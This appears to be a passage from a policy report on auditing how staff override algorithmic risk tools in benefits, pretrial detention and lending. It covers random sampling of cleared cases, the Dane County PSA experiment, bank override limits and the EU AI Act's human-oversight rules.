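The panel in the example could judge every claim from its file. With a larger caseload, the agency could have the panel check a random sample of the claims nobody would otherwise review. If the panel checked 300 of 100,000 cleared claims and found 24 overpayments, the estimated overpayment rate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests were a narrower version of this method, covering only alerts just under the cutoff.

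An agency can sample some cases more heavily, such as those where staff overrode an AI clearance, if it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Because the agency set those chances itself, it can correct for verification bias without guessing why staff chose certain cases.

The method works only if the panel can recognize a correct decision and nobody swaps out awkward cases. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes, most of which goes to checking people who did nothing wrong. Rereading a file the agency already holds intrudes little on them, but demanding bank statements from people nobody suspects is harder to justify.

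### Randomizing borderline decisions

Rereading files can't recover outcomes that never happened. For those, the institution has to release the person or make the loan.

A detention agency could release a random tenth of the people whom its tool recommends releasing but its officers want to detain. If 15 of 100 people released this way were arrested, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 22%, low enough to reject a stated risk of 30%. The result would apply only to people like those in the random selection, and only if officers followed that selection.

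Learning this would mean up to 15 arrests that detention might have prevented, some perhaps for serious crimes whose victims never agreed to the experiment. The other 85 people would avoid a needless detention. Such an experiment is easiest to defend when there is real doubt about which decision is better. It should only spare people from adverse action, because detaining someone whom officers would have released, just to fill a gap in the data, would be indefensible. Officers should be able to exclude a person who has made a specific threat, but they should log each exclusion. Otherwise, they could use exclusions to keep detaining the people the experiment is meant to study.

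### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

An office can also use differences among its staff to recover some missing outcomes without changing any decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that rely on the nearly random assignment of cases to decision-makers, including the bail study by Angelova and colleagues.

Suppose that an office randomly assigns its officers people to whom the earlier tool gave a 30% risk of arrest. For every 1,000 people they receive, lenient officers release 900, of whom 130 are arrested, while strict officers release 400, of whom 48 are arrested. As before, the strict officers' records cannot rule out the tool's 30%. The lenient officers' records put the rate at no more than 23%, even if all 100 people they did not release would have been arrested. Because both groups receive similar people, that limit applies to everyone.

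The records also allow an estimate of the arrest rate among people whose release depended on which officer they got. The lenient officers released 500 more people and saw 82 more arrests, a rate of 16.4%. This estimate also assumes that lenient officers would release everyone whom strict officers release. That assumption fails if, say, strict officers are tougher on theft but easier on drunk driving. Another assumption is that officers affect arrests only through the decision to release, which wouldn't be true if the lenient ones also arranged closer supervision.

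The comparison costs little and puts no one at additional risk, but it works only if some officers are lenient. ICE's New York office made almost no lenient decisions in 2018, so an auditor would have had little to learn from.

### The Dane County experiment

An override rate includes disagreements that would have occurred if staff had never seen the model's advice. Researchers can separate these from the effect of seeing the advice by showing it in a random selection of cases. The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment did this at first court hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers calculated the tool's recommendation in every case, whether or not the court saw it.

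| Tool's recommendation | Court set cash bail, advice hidden | Court set cash bail, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

These counts, from Ben-Michael and colleagues, suggest that the court moved toward the tool's recommendation whether it was a flag or a clear. Seeing a flag raised the use of cash bail by about eight percentage points, and seeing a clear lowered it by about three. The difference between those effects could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show selective deference. If an office deferred selectively, one row would change much more than the other. An auditor would still have to check that both rows had room to change, since a flag can't raise the detention rate of an office that already detains everyone.

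The design also gets around part of the missing-outcome problem. A needless bail decision is one imposed on a person who would have committed no new crime if released without it. Nobody can count these decisions directly, but random assignment makes the total number of such people about equal in two groups of the same size. Therefore:

needless bail (hidden) − needless bail (shown) = released without a new crime (shown) − released without a new crime (hidden)

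If the court releases 720 people who commit no new crime when it sees the AI's advice, and 700 when it doesn't, the advice has prevented 20 needless bail decisions. Researchers can calculate this difference even though the total number of needless decisions is unknown, and they can do so separately for people the AI flags and people it clears.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this approach on 1,891 cases and found that seeing the advice did not significantly improve the court's accuracy. For new crimes, the court did better than a hypothetical system that always followed the tool, if a needless bail decision was counted as at least 1.78 times as harmful as a missed crime. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive. Reporting results for a range of ratios lets readers apply their own view of the two harms.

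The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. It also found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess was that the tool sorted people poorly by risk and that bail decisions changed the behavior of only about 5% of them. An experiment can therefore show no benefit even when staff take the advice seriously.

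The analysis assumes that the advice affected defendants only through the bail decision. But lawyers on both sides also saw the advice, and the court could add conditions such as monitoring, so the advice might have affected defendants in other ways. Staff might also learn how the tool scores people and apply the same reasoning when its advice is hidden.

Hiding advice raises fewer ethical problems than randomizing releases, because a person still decides every case. Defendants in custody were told that they were in the study, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019). The larger drawback was delay, since the county planned to start providing the tool's advice for all defendants in custody in January 2020, four years before the final report.

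### High-side and low-side overrides in lending

Lenders have long sorted overrides of a system's decisions by direction. Open Risk Manual, a reference work on financial risk, defines a high-side override as rejecting an applicant whom the system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one it would reject.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997) told national banks to review reports on how overrides performed, and listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had seen. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a bank examiners' manual whose text dates from March 2007, tells examiners to check how many overrides a bank makes, what types they are, and how they affect the quality of its loans. It warns that a bank with many overrides might as well have no cutoff.

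Banks can track low-side overrides, where they approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, by seeing who repays. They have no repayment record for high-side overrides, where they reject applicants who scored above it, because they never made the loans. The usual reports are therefore better at exposing risky lending than needless rejections.

*Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, says that a bank with many high-side overrides (rejections of applicants who passed its cutoff) should consider approving a small portion of those applicants to see how they perform. The FDIC manual says it would be too expensive to lend to rejected applicants just to improve a model. But FICO's proposal covers only applicants who passed the cutoff, so the expected losses should be lower.

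According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew its 1997 guidance on April 17, 2026, along with its 2011 guidance on model risk and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, the kind of system U.S. Bank had capped. The replacement, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), advises banks to compare model outputs with real outcomes and to have independent experts challenge their models. It doesn't mention overrides, so banks can choose whether to track them by direction. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

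### Remedies and how to evade them

The CSG Justice Center recommends that staff justify decisions that depart from an assessment. This discourages overrides, so when a tool favors one outcome, staff are less likely to choose the other. At ICE after 2017, it meant that staff had to explain releases but not detentions. A fairer rule would set the same standard for overriding the tool whether it flags or clears someone, and would also require written reasons for a sample of decisions that agree with it.

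The evidence on requiring staff to give written reasons is discouraging. Under a 2022 settlement, ICE's New York office had to complete a worksheet for each case, but it continued to detain almost everyone. Staff can also satisfy the requirement with stock phrases, which is why FICO advises lenders to eliminate codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". Supervisors could reject reasons based on factors the score already includes. Under that test, more than half of the discretionary overrides in federal probation would have been open to challenge.

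An institution could require a second person to review outputs that favor it before acting on them. Extra review can change many decisions, as it did in Meta's cross-check program, though Meta did not show that its reviewers were right. A second reviewer with the same incentives may approve everything in seconds. Hiding the first decision from that reviewer and adding test files with known answers would make automatic approval easier to detect.

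**Limits on overrides.** BankersOnline, a trade site, describes an informal belief among lenders that examiners looked more closely at override rates above 10%. A single limit cannot show which direction overrides go, since an office could use all of its permitted overrides on clears. A contributor to the forum thread *Pricing and UW exception management for FL purpose* describes a bank that set separate limits of 15% for low-side and 10% for high-side overrides during a six-month trial. The bank then compared its loans with expectations and lowered the limits to 10% and 5%. This is only an anecdote, and it includes no figures on whether decisions improved.

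Separate limits make a one-way pattern harder to hide. But they also block justified overrides once staff reach a limit, and managers can get around it by changing the threshold or the tool's recommendations, as ICE did.

**Auditors with access to raw scores.** Auditors with the original scores can do the calculations in the 1,000-claim example without relying on the institution's summary. They also need the software's past settings to find any caps or changed thresholds. Under the New York settlement, regular data helped the plaintiffs' lawyers show that ICE was not complying, but by then the office had continued the practice for about three years.

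Institutions should record the model's output, the human decision and the eventual outcome in separate fields of the training data, and leave the outcome blank if it is unknown. They should also record how they learned each outcome, because outcomes found through random checks are more representative than those found through appeals. Separate fields keep false labels out of the data but can't supply missing outcomes. The evidence for this method comes from simulations of false labels, not from agencies that have tried it. The method fails if engineers fill the blanks with "no fraud" or train on the decision field because it has no gaps.

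### The EU AI Act's oversight rules

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, override its output and stop it.

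These general requirements don't address whether overrides mostly go in one direction. Article 14 warns against relying too much on a system, but an official who accepted every flag and overrode the system in most cleared cases could argue that he was exercising the independence it protects. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider has little control over the targets and fear of blame that lead an agency's staff to favor one outcome.

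Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains one asymmetric safeguard. At least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but ignoring a match requires no confirmation. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The rule guards against mistaken matches, but it covers only this type of system.

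The oversight rules don't yet apply. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, which may make it easier to compare how overrides affect different groups.
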